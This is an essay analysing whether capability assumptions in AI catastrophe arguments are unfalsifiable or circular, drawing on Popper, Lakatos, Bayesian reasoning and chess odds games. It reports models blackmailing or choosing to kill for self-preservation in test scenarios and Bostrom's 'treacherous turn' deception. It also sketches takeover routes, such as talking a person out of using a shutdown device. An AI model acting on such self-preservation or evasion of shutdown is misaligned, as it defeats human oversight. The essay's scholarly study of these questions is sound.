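# Unfalsifiable Capability Assumptions in Arguments for Catastrophic AI Risk

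## Capability assumptions, falsifiability and begging the question

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rely on a system far more capable than any that exists. In their barest form they go like this:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than any human at almost every mental task.
2. That superintelligence will be misaligned: it will have goals, or behave in ways, that its developers did not intend.
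3. A misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity.

The conclusion of the argument is that an AI will defeat humanity, either by killing everyone or by disempowering people, which means permanently ending their meaningful control over their future. Most people who take the argument seriously would add "probably" or "possibly" to each line of it.

Critics object that the argument for catastrophic AI risk can't be tested, or that it assumes its conclusion. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his view, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen regards such claims as religious speculation. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls the best-known recent version, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, fundamentally untestable. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which part of the argument they mean.

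Lines 1 and 3 contain capability assumptions, which are premises about what an AI system can do. Line 2 concerns the goals the system would have or how it would tend to behave. The distinction matters because critics call both kinds of premise unfalsifiable, and a good defense of one may not help the other. For example, proof that a machine can break into any computer would not show whether it would ever try.

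### Three kinds of capability claim

An existence claim has the form "someone will build a system able to do X". A conditional claim has the form "a system able to do X would cause Y". A definitional claim states what a word means, as in "'superintelligence' means a system able to do X".

Philosophers often put the argument in conditional form. *AI Safety* (2024) describes the worry that if people create an AI with superhuman capacities, it could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and some of those goals might require destroying humanity. Someone can accept this conditional and still believe that no such AI is possible. The conditional would be false if a superhuman system turned out to be unable to achieve its goals.

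Definitions cause more trouble, because they can pass for claims about the world. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* reports the mathematician I. J. Good's thesis that a "sufficiently advanced" machine intelligence could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. If "sufficiently advanced" means "advanced enough to build a smarter machine", the first step of the thesis is true by definition, and the substantive question is whether anyone will build such a machine. If it means something people could check separately, such as "as good at AI research as the best human engineers", the thesis is a claim about the world and might be wrong. Many disputed sentences in this literature can be read either way.

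### Popper's criterion

The word "falsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted a way to tell empirical science from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. The positivists had proposed that a statement is scientific if experience could verify it. Popper argues in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that this would exclude the laws of nature, since no number of white swans establishes that all swans are white. One black swan is enough to show that they are not, so he asked instead whether experience could refute a statement. He wrote of natural laws that "the more they prohibit the more they say". "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it.

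A single observation can prove an existence claim, unlike a law. One sighting of a white raven proves that white ravens exist, but a long search that finds none doesn't refute the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives this as one of Popper's reasons for rejecting verification as the test of science, since "unicorns exist" would have counted as scientific.

A capability claim with no date has this logical form. One example is "an AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis", a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. At least one reader has drawn that prediction from *The Power of Intelligence*, an early essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of AI catastrophe. Nothing could have counted decisively against the prediction, since each year without a proof left all the later years open. On 20 November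 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to the mathematician Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the prediction came true even though it had been unfalsifiable.

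A prediction about AI capabilities needs a deadline and a clear threshold to be refutable. "An AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2020" was an empirical claim, and it was false. But Alpöge worked with Claude, so a prediction that an AI would do it alone also needs a rule about how much human help is allowed. "Much better than any human at almost every mental task" is vaguer still. When the deadline arrives, the two sides could look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. For a claim this broad, the threshold would in practice be a list of tasks and a pass mark.

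An existence claim can also become testable as part of a larger theory. Popper's example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, so they knew what to look for. A theory of AI progress that predicted which abilities should appear at a given amount of computing power would make line 1 testable in the same way.

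The criterion has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to use it against line 1. "No AI will ever prove the Riemann hypothesis" is falsifiable, and events have now falsified it. Flat denials of future capability all have the approved form, and undated predictions of capability all lack it, whichever of them happen to be true. Popper did not treat "unfalsifiable" as a synonym for "false" or even for "meaningless"; the criterion separates two kinds of meaningful statement. Popper also offered it as a convention, useful to people who share certain aims for science, and granted that unfalsifiable speculation such as early atomism had helped science along. (Some defenders of the AI argument go further and treat falsifiability as a relation between two theories, so that neither can lack it alone.)

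Popper conceded that anyone can always escape refutation by adding a hypothesis or changing a definition after the fact, and he proposed that empirical method should forbid this. The word "superintelligence" makes such escapes easy. If a very capable misaligned system appeared and its developers contained it without much difficulty, a defender of line 3 could reply that it was not really a superintelligence. Sceptics make a similar move when they say, after a machine masters a task, that the task never required intelligence.

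### Untestable in principle, and untestable in time

Line 3 is falsifiable in Popper's sense. If someone built a misaligned superintelligence and it tried and failed to defeat humanity, line 3 would be refuted. But if the line is true, the people who run this test will either die or be left with no power to act on the result.

A claim can also be testable in practice, meaning that people can make an observation, in time to act on it, that would count for or against the claim. The claim that an asteroid will strike the earth in thirty years is testable in this sense, because the same calculation gives the asteroid's expected position next month. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence differs from the asteroid in this respect. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they separate the time before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone from the time after, and write, "Ideas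 and theories can only be tested before the gap."

Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for predictions about earlier, weaker systems. This narrows the dispute to how much we can learn from the experiments we can run, since both sides can accept that the decisive one is unavailable. Claims about what would happen in untried cases are common. An engineer knows that a thread rated for one pound will snap under two without testing that particular thread, because people have broken many similar ones. To support line 3 in the same way, we would need to identify systems we can test that are similar enough to the one it describes, if there are any.

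### Evidence by degrees

Refutation is all or nothing, and most evidence about AI isn't like that. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of an observation, handles the cases in between. Let T be a theory on which AI is heading for catastrophe and R its only rival, on which it is not. Let E be an observation. Then

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / [P(E given T) × P(T) + P(E given R) × P(R)]

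P(T) is the prior, the probability someone assigns to the theory before making the observation. Suppose it is 10%, which leaves 90% for the rival. Let E be a quiet year, one in which no AI system causes a major disaster, and suppose a quiet year is 99% likely if the rival is true. How much a quiet year changes the probability of T then depends on how likely a quiet year is if T is true.

| Chance of a quiet year if T is true | Chance if R is true | P(T) after a quiet year | P(T) after a year with a disaster |
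|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.6% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 5.3% | 85% |

In the middle row, the theory's probability after a quiet year is 0.095 (0.95 × 0.10) divided by 0.986 (0.095 + 0.99 × 0.90), or 9.6%. These small losses add up. If the years are independent, seventeen quiet years in the middle row lower the theory's probability about as much as one in the bottom row. The right-hand column shows the corresponding gains. Someone whose theory gives a quiet year a 50% chance would drop from 10% to about 5% if nothing happens, and rise to about 85% if something does.

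The probability in the top row doesn't change because the theory and its rival predict the observation equally well. If that holds for every observation anyone can make in time, the theory stays at 10%. A critic who sets the theory aside because nobody can test it has in effect lowered its probability from 10% to zero, which no observation justifies. A defender who says that recent events support the theory must accept that other events would have counted against it, or else the recent events were not support.

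An untestable theory, then, gains no support and keeps its prior, so the dispute is about where the prior comes from. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares "P(doom)", the field's half-joking name for the probability that AI destroys humanity, with the work of John Graunt, who used London's parish death records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anybody with the same records could redo his calculation, but no such records exist for superintelligences. A prior for T has to come from an argument about which past cases resemble this one, or from a theory of what intelligence can do. The record of earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, suggests a low prior, while the record of what humans have done to less intelligent species suggests a higher one. Most of the difficulty is in choosing between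 those comparisons, and attaching a percentage doesn't resolve it.

### Begging the question

The other charge against the argument is that it begs the question, meaning that it uses a premise that nobody who doubted the conclusion would have reason to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives two versions. In one, the premise repeats the conclusion in other words, as when someone argues that free speech benefits the state because unlimited liberty of expression is good for the community. In the other, the arguer uses a word as if everyone agreed that it applied. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people who disagree about capital punishment also disagree about whether it is murder, so "capital punishment is murder, therefore it is wrong" will not persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion.

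An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so granting the premises of any valid argument means granting its conclusion. The argument about superintelligence is therefore not circular merely because its three premises entail its conclusion. "P, therefore P" is also valid, as *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) observes, and so is every sound proof in geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats begging the question as an epistemic fault, which concerns people's reasons for believing the premises. The test is whether a doubter could have independent grounds for each premise, and a doubter could for the three lines above. Plenty of people expect superintelligence and think it will be friendly, and others find line 3 obvious and line 1 absurd.

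The argument begs the question if its author defines "superintelligence" as a system able to defeat humanity. Line 3 is then true by definition, like "murder is wrong", and line 1 becomes the claim that someone will build a machine able to defeat humanity, which is much of what the doubter disputes. I suspect the more common problem is equivocation, where the word changes meaning partway through the argument. In line 1 it means "better than humans at mental tasks", which the trend in AI makes fairly easy to believe, but by line 3 it means "able to overpower everyone".

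### The risk as a product

Probabilities make the shift easier to catch. The chance that all three lines come true is

P(capability) × P(misaligned, given capability) × P(catastrophe, given both)

where "catastrophe" means extinction or disempowerment. This is an identity of probability theory, so nobody has to accept a theory of AI to use it. It covers one route only. Catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose, or that weaker systems cause, come on top.

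Suppose someone puts the three factors at 50%, 40% and 50%, which gives a product of 10%, and then redefines "capability" so that only systems able to defeat humanity qualify. Assuming this extra power is equally likely in aligned and misaligned systems, and that a misaligned system with the power would use it, the factors become 25%, 40% and 100%, and the product is still 10%. The redefinition shifts the uncertainty from the last factor to the first without reducing it. But a writer who combines the 50% from the looser definition with the 100% from the stricter one gets 20%, which doubles the estimate only because "capability" is used in two senses.

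Each factor here is a load-bearing premise, meaning that without it the conclusion no longer follows or becomes much less probable. Halving any factor halves the product. The middle factor is the probability of misalignment conditional on the assumed capability. A survey of how today's chatbots behave does not measure that probability, and may or may not be a good guide to it. Barnett and colleagues direct much of their charge of unfalsifiability at claims about what an AI would want, which belong to this middle factor, so defending only the capability assumptions would not answer that part of their case.

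## The case that untestable capability claims weaken the argument

Critics make four complaints about the argument for catastrophic AI risk: that nobody can test it before the event, that its defenders explain away every result afterwards, that these defenders define superintelligence so that it cannot lose, and that the probabilities they give have no sound basis. The complaints about testing and hindsight mostly concern what an AI would want, and they are much weaker when the question is only what it could do. The complaint about definitions is entirely about capability.

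### No test before the event

In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen asked people who expect AI to kill everyone what their testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. He also asked, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" He wrote that these questions mostly went unanswered, apart from the reply that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. The question about a danger zone is the most practical, since an answer would name a warning sign to look for in advance.

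Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, founders of the job-automation company Mechanize, make the same demand in more detail. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AIs trained with anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from human ones. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk reveals little about an AI's goals, because developers train AIs to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

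The comparison to a coworker's cookies is partly fair, since a sinister motive doesn't become likely just because it would fit the behaviour. But people trust a coworker's cookies because they already know a great deal about coworkers, and the two sides dispute the equivalent knowledge about AI. Training also makes friendly talk about equally likely whatever the AI's goals are, so by Bayes' theorem such talk is only weak evidence about those goals.

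Yudkowsky and Soares do count some behaviour as evidence, including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and the choice by several models to kill a human to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented. Barnett and colleagues object that all of this behaviour is recognisably human and so fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are comparing the alien theory with a different one, that AIs are easy to make nice. Blackmail is evidence against that theory, but it is much weaker evidence for alien drives over human ones. One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that the difference hardly matters, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

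Barnett and colleagues concede a good deal about capability in their essay, and do not treat very capable AI as an untestable fantasy. They expect AIs "powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not others", and compare them with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They think this middle period will give people time to correct mistakes, while Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets one try. Some arguments for catastrophe also don't depend on a theory of AI motives, so refuting Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about alien drives would not refute them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, locates the fundamental danger in the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not a rogue system gets out of control.

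Capability claims are also easier to test in advance. Lazar observes in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* that it is hard to make well-grounded, falsifiable statements about the future, except about very broad trends or in narrowly quantifiable domains. Many AI abilities fall in such domains. Developers can measure how well each new system writes programs or finds flaws in software, and a forecast of those results can prove wrong within a year. Writers on existential risk from AI don't always make such testable forecasts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

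Line 3 of the argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity, is harder to test in this way. Nobody has a scale for measuring how close a system is to being able to overpower everyone, and the people debating the claim haven't agreed which partial results would count as evidence. Among the argument's claims about capability, this is the one to which the objection about testing still applies.

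### Explaining results after the fact

Barnett had already made a related complaint in 2024, in reply to an announcement by MIRI. He wrote that its researchers rarely offer novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, and that he knew of no major prediction of theirs in twenty years that events had confirmed. He still saw some risk of extinction from AI this century, but put it below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to him to put it above 80% unless the world paused development. In the Mechanize essay, he and his coauthors add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then said that their theories had been compatible with the new evidence.

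The philosopher Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, devised a test for this kind of behaviour. He had noticed that scientists almost never drop a good theory because of one bad result, and that they are often right not to. In the 1840s, Uranus was off the path calculated from Newton's theory. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, they proposed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but they never found it.

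Lakatos divided a theory into a "hard core", which its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions they are willing to change. A research programme is progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating if the changes only make it fit what its supporters already know. Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, because it can recover.

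The hard core of the AI argument is roughly that a system much smarter than people, with the wrong goals, would defeat them. Assumptions about how engineers will build such a system and what its early versions will be like belong to the protective belt. On Lakatos's test, defenders were entitled to switch from talking about hand-written programs to language models, provided the revised theory then predicted something nobody had yet seen.

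Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, which is sometimes true. Nobody can predict when a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. The same physics also predicts that about half of any large sample will decay within a minute, which anybody can check. A theory strong enough to predict the endpoint usually has some consequences along the way, even if they aren't the ones a critic would have picked. Barnett calls Yudkowsky's answer a cop-out, and it is one unless the defender can point to such consequences.

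### What the theorists predicted, and when

Defenders of the argument have made some falsifiable predictions about capabilities. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, and this proved wrong. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) counts the sixty years since then without an intelligence explosion as grounds for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". Those years are evidence against Good's timetable, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine able to do AI research would speed up that research, since for nearly all of that time no such machine existed.

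Yudkowsky's record of predicting AI capabilities is mixed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one small project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world once its AI began to improve itself. So far, the leading systems have come from companies with very large computing budgets and close competitors. Critics also point out that he was dismissive of neural networks and played down the importance of computing power, both of which today's systems depend on.

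Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. In November 2021 he and the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave odds on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano settled on about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one. This is weak evidence for catastrophe, though, because Christiano also takes that risk seriously, and the two were disagreeing about how suddenly AI would improve.

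Some predictions were about motives. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs pursuing almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, unless their designers took special care. In 2025, researchers found that models in invented scenarios would blackmail or kill to preserve themselves, which is the sort of result his argument led people to expect. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. If he is right, earlier systems should show some deception, which researchers have since observed, but also long stretches of good behaviour, so reassuring evidence can't do much to weaken an argument that relies on his warning.

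By Lakatos's standard, the programme has had a few successes, and the accusation that it never makes clear predictions is too strong. On capability, critics would have a better case if they argued that its best-known proponents have often been wrong, which is a different fault from unfalsifiability. A defender who replies that the programme does make clear predictions has to admit the ones that failed.

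### Winning by definition

Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, accused Bostrom of assuming in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "that large intelligence entails virtual omnipotence", a complaint that concerns capability alone. His review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the following year. Davis saw the assumption most clearly in Bostrom's hope that, if all went well, a superintelligence would virtually eliminate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes and, as ruler of the world, end war.

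As a safeguard, Davis suggested hiding a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that would cut the power or set off a small grenade when it received a signal. A defender might answer that a superintelligence would find a way round this. If the defender gives the same answer to every obstacle, then "superintelligence" has come to mean "something that gets round obstacles", and no fact could count against the claim. A more substantive answer would describe a way round, such as persuading the person with the transmitter not to use it. Davis could then dispute whether any system will be that persuasive.

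Bostrom's own definition doesn't have this fault. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he needs further argument to get from there to power over the world. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (February 2015) defends him by arguing that an AI could have a decisive advantage over humans without being all-powerful, as humans have over chimpanzees. The reply grants that a link between intelligence and power would be trivial if "intelligence" named a kind of power. It then recommends using the word for "the kind of power that doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength", which is awkward in an answer to Davis. But MIRI's argument doesn't make the machine's victory true by definition, because it admits obstacles that could hold a superintelligence back. If a breakthrough required a massive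 particle accelerator, a fast-thinking AI would have to wait for one, and people would find it easier to monitor.

Yudkowsky and Soares face the same objection. They define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world". According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book, this assumes the conclusion, because it makes any sufficiently intelligent system a world-shaping agent by definition. A system can predict without steering. Google Maps, for example, predicts how long a commute will take but cannot drive the car.

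The reviewer is right about the word "intelligent" but overestimates what follows from it. Under this definition, a system that only predicts is not very intelligent, however well it predicts. But the definition doesn't settle whether a company will build a system that also steers, or whether that system would steer well enough to defeat everyone else. The review's better argument is that markets and societies would react to an AI's interventions, and that some complex systems are hard to predict efficiently, however much computing power anyone uses. Yudkowsky and Soares can dispute that argument, but their definition doesn't refute it.

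Other critics want to drop the concept altogether. The governance scholar Milton Mueller, in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), calls general machine intelligence an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, answers the claim that superintelligence is meaningless by citing a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the standard objections to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, a system that outperformed every human expert on each of a long list of tasks would clearly be superintelligent, and one could say so without mentioning whom it could defeat.

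Davis's complaint therefore applies to particular uses of the word and not to the concept itself.

### Probabilities without a basis

Someone could define the term carefully, grant that no decisive test is available, and still offer a probability. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on such numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, as car insurers do, by deriving it from a trusted model, or by using personal judgment. For asteroids, scientists combine the first two methods, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. Extinction by AI has no such record or model, so forecasters have only personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

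The numbers certainly vary. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Expert forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

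Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show which forecasters to believe about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. They compare the two using the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

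This figure depends on giving the two forecasters different questions, so that chance differences between the questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. With true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, roughly 1,000 of those questions concern events with a chance below 1%. The cautious forecaster expects ten of these events to happen, and only about five do. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events will almost certainly see none of them happen, which would have only a 5% chance if their forecasts were right. So a habit of exaggerating rare dangers is detectable, but nobody can show that skill in forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, because similar past cases are lacking.

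*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds a distinction between speculative risks and other risks. It calls a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and further observation or research could show this. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, they say, because it reflects events that haven't been decided yet. Catastrophic misalignment is speculative by their definition, because it rests on assumptions about AI systems that may prove false.

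The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Someone with complete foreknowledge would give nuclear war a probability of either 0% or 100%, and would do the same for AI catastrophe. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts the distinction for the sake of argument and places AI closer to nuclear war than to the asteroid.

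The argument for catastrophe seems to involve two kinds of uncertainty. Research might establish whether a system of a given design could deceive its testers, much as it could establish the path of the asteroid 2024 YR4. Whether a government or company will build that system depends on choices that people haven't made. A risk being "speculative", as Narayanan and Kapoor define the word, is no reason to neglect it, since astronomers took YR4 seriously enough to keep measuring it. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that nobody can test the argument before the event, because if catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk in this sense, research can make progress on it.

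Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such research but object to coercion based on guesses, arguing that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In a later essay, which Downes summarises and disputes, they oppose extraordinary interventions because these restrict activity over "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". The AI Futures Project replies that in March 2020 some commentators thought a Covid-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about, because it depended on assumptions not yet proved. The group admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It asks only that people who are very uncertain about a danger not act as if they were certain of safety.

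The numbers are weaker for some of the three factors of the risk than for others. For capability, forecasters at least have models to argue about, such as estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, although Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these tenuous. They found quantitative models most lacking where participants in the 2022 tournament judged how likely a bad outcome would be once powerful AI existed. Granting the capability for the sake of argument therefore leaves only the two factors with the least evidence.

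## The case that superhuman capability can be granted without circularity

Defenders of the argument often admit that they cannot say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) compares the contest to a game between a person and a modern chess program, in which people can predict that the program will win even though they cannot predict its moves. If this kind of prediction is sound, people can assume that a system is very capable and reason about the outcome without describing its plan or assuming that it wins.

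### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the advantages that machines have over brains, which *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also store more and copy itself in minutes. Such a system might find strategies that depend on science nobody has yet, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

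The comparison explains why a defender might be unable to name the winning weapon, since no officer in 1825 could have described a guided missile. But a modern army wins with equipment as well as knowledge, and that equipment took generations of industry to make. A missile engineer sent back to 1825 with only their knowledge would lose to the regiment. The comparison therefore leaves open how quickly a superintelligence could turn its knowledge into working equipment.

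Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be quick. They expect a superintelligence to learn more than human scientists do from existing data, run simulations, build in wide margins wherever it was unsure, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed research up a great deal, but doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people. They disagree about engineering, and neither side tries to settle the question by definition. The book's online supplement, in *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the time problem and the objection that an AI is stuck inside a computer among the objections the book answers.

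### Predicting the winner of a chess game

The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, and the human record is 2882. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 818 points this comes to about 0.99. A spectator who can't predict Stockfish's next move can therefore be almost certain that it will beat a human champion. The prediction isn't circular, because ratings summarise past games whose results could have been different.

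The argument from chess depends on knowing that skill matters in chess. A reader commenting on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an essay by the blogger titotal, pointed out that anyone who knows the right replies in noughts and crosses can draw with any machine. Another reader mentioned the weather, which is so chaotic that a much smarter forecaster would have little advantage in predicting it a year ahead. We know from the record of games how much skill matters in chess, but we have no such record for a struggle between humanity and a superintelligence.

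Chess also has fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and equal starting positions. A real conflict would probably have none of these features. An AI that had just escaped from its developers might control very little, while people still controlled the power stations and the armies. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, show how the stronger player fares from a worse starting position.

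titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, tried this against Stockfish. In an ordinary game titotal's estimated chance of winning was 1 in 1.3 million. With Stockfish missing a rook, it took titotal about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win, and Stockfish could not reliably win without its queen. Readers objected that Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. One of them suggested building an engine that exploited the mistakes people really make.

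Developers working with another engine, Leela Chess Zero, later did this by training versions of it to play without certain pieces against programs that imitate human players, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds programs. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

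| Leela starts without | Opponent | Pace for the human | Leela's points | Human points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | David Navara, March 2024 | fast | 3 | 7 |
| a knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | fast | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 14 | 2 |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | blitz | 44.5 | 14.5 |
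| a rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, 2025 | 90 minutes | 22 | 9 |
| a queen (opponent gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | blitz | 14 | 20 |

A rook is normally a winning advantage between equal players, yet some of the best players in the world took only a quarter of the points from a program that started without one. In the last contest, grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower of two blitz speeds, and only Xiong came out ahead.

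Preparation mattered a great deal. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and between their matches the developers replaced an ordinary Leela network with one they had trained for odds games. The network that lost to Navara was far better than any human at normal chess, but it couldn't make up for a missing knight. A superintelligence might have plenty of practice at writing software and persuading people, but it would have none at taking over the world.

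Humans did better against Leela when they had more time to think. Leela Chess Zero estimates Leela's playing strength without a rook at about 2900 when its opponents play blitz and about 2300 when they have ninety minutes each, although Leela played at blitz speed in both cases. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with an hour for each game, was leading 4–3 against Leela, which played without a knight, when the last game began, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). These results are less reassuring outside chess, where a fast machine doesn't have to wait for a human to act.

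A weaker player can also steer towards positions in which skill matters less. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, Pablo Restrepo, whose rating on the chess site Lichess was about 2080, described playing fourteen blitz games against Leela, which started without a rook. He blocked the board with pawns, shuffled his king, and drew five games and lost nine. Keeping an AI on a closed computer system is a similar tactic, and humanity would only need to avoid losing.

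The rules of chess forbid much of what a clever side with few resources would try, such as making alliances, hiding, or gathering strength in secret. They also forbid the other side from switching the machine off. The odds games are good evidence that resources don't always beat intelligence, but they can't show how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome.

### Assuming a system without predicting it

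The book's title is a conditional, so someone can accept it without expecting a superintelligence. An engineer can likewise say that a dam would flood the town if it burst without expecting it to burst. The engineer supposes only the burst and infers the flood from it, so the argument doesn't beg the question.

But a conditional gives people little reason to act unless they think the "if" part might come true. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. If superintelligence were impossible, the treaty would end useful research without preventing anything. So they also need an existence premise, and Kraus quotes them as writing that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". The premise begs the question only if they can't offer a doubter any independent reason to believe it.

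Some AI executives openly plan to build superintelligence and stand to make a great deal of money if they succeed. The project is therefore unlikely to fail for lack of trying, but sincere intent and a profit motive are weak evidence that it will work, since alchemists had both and never made gold.

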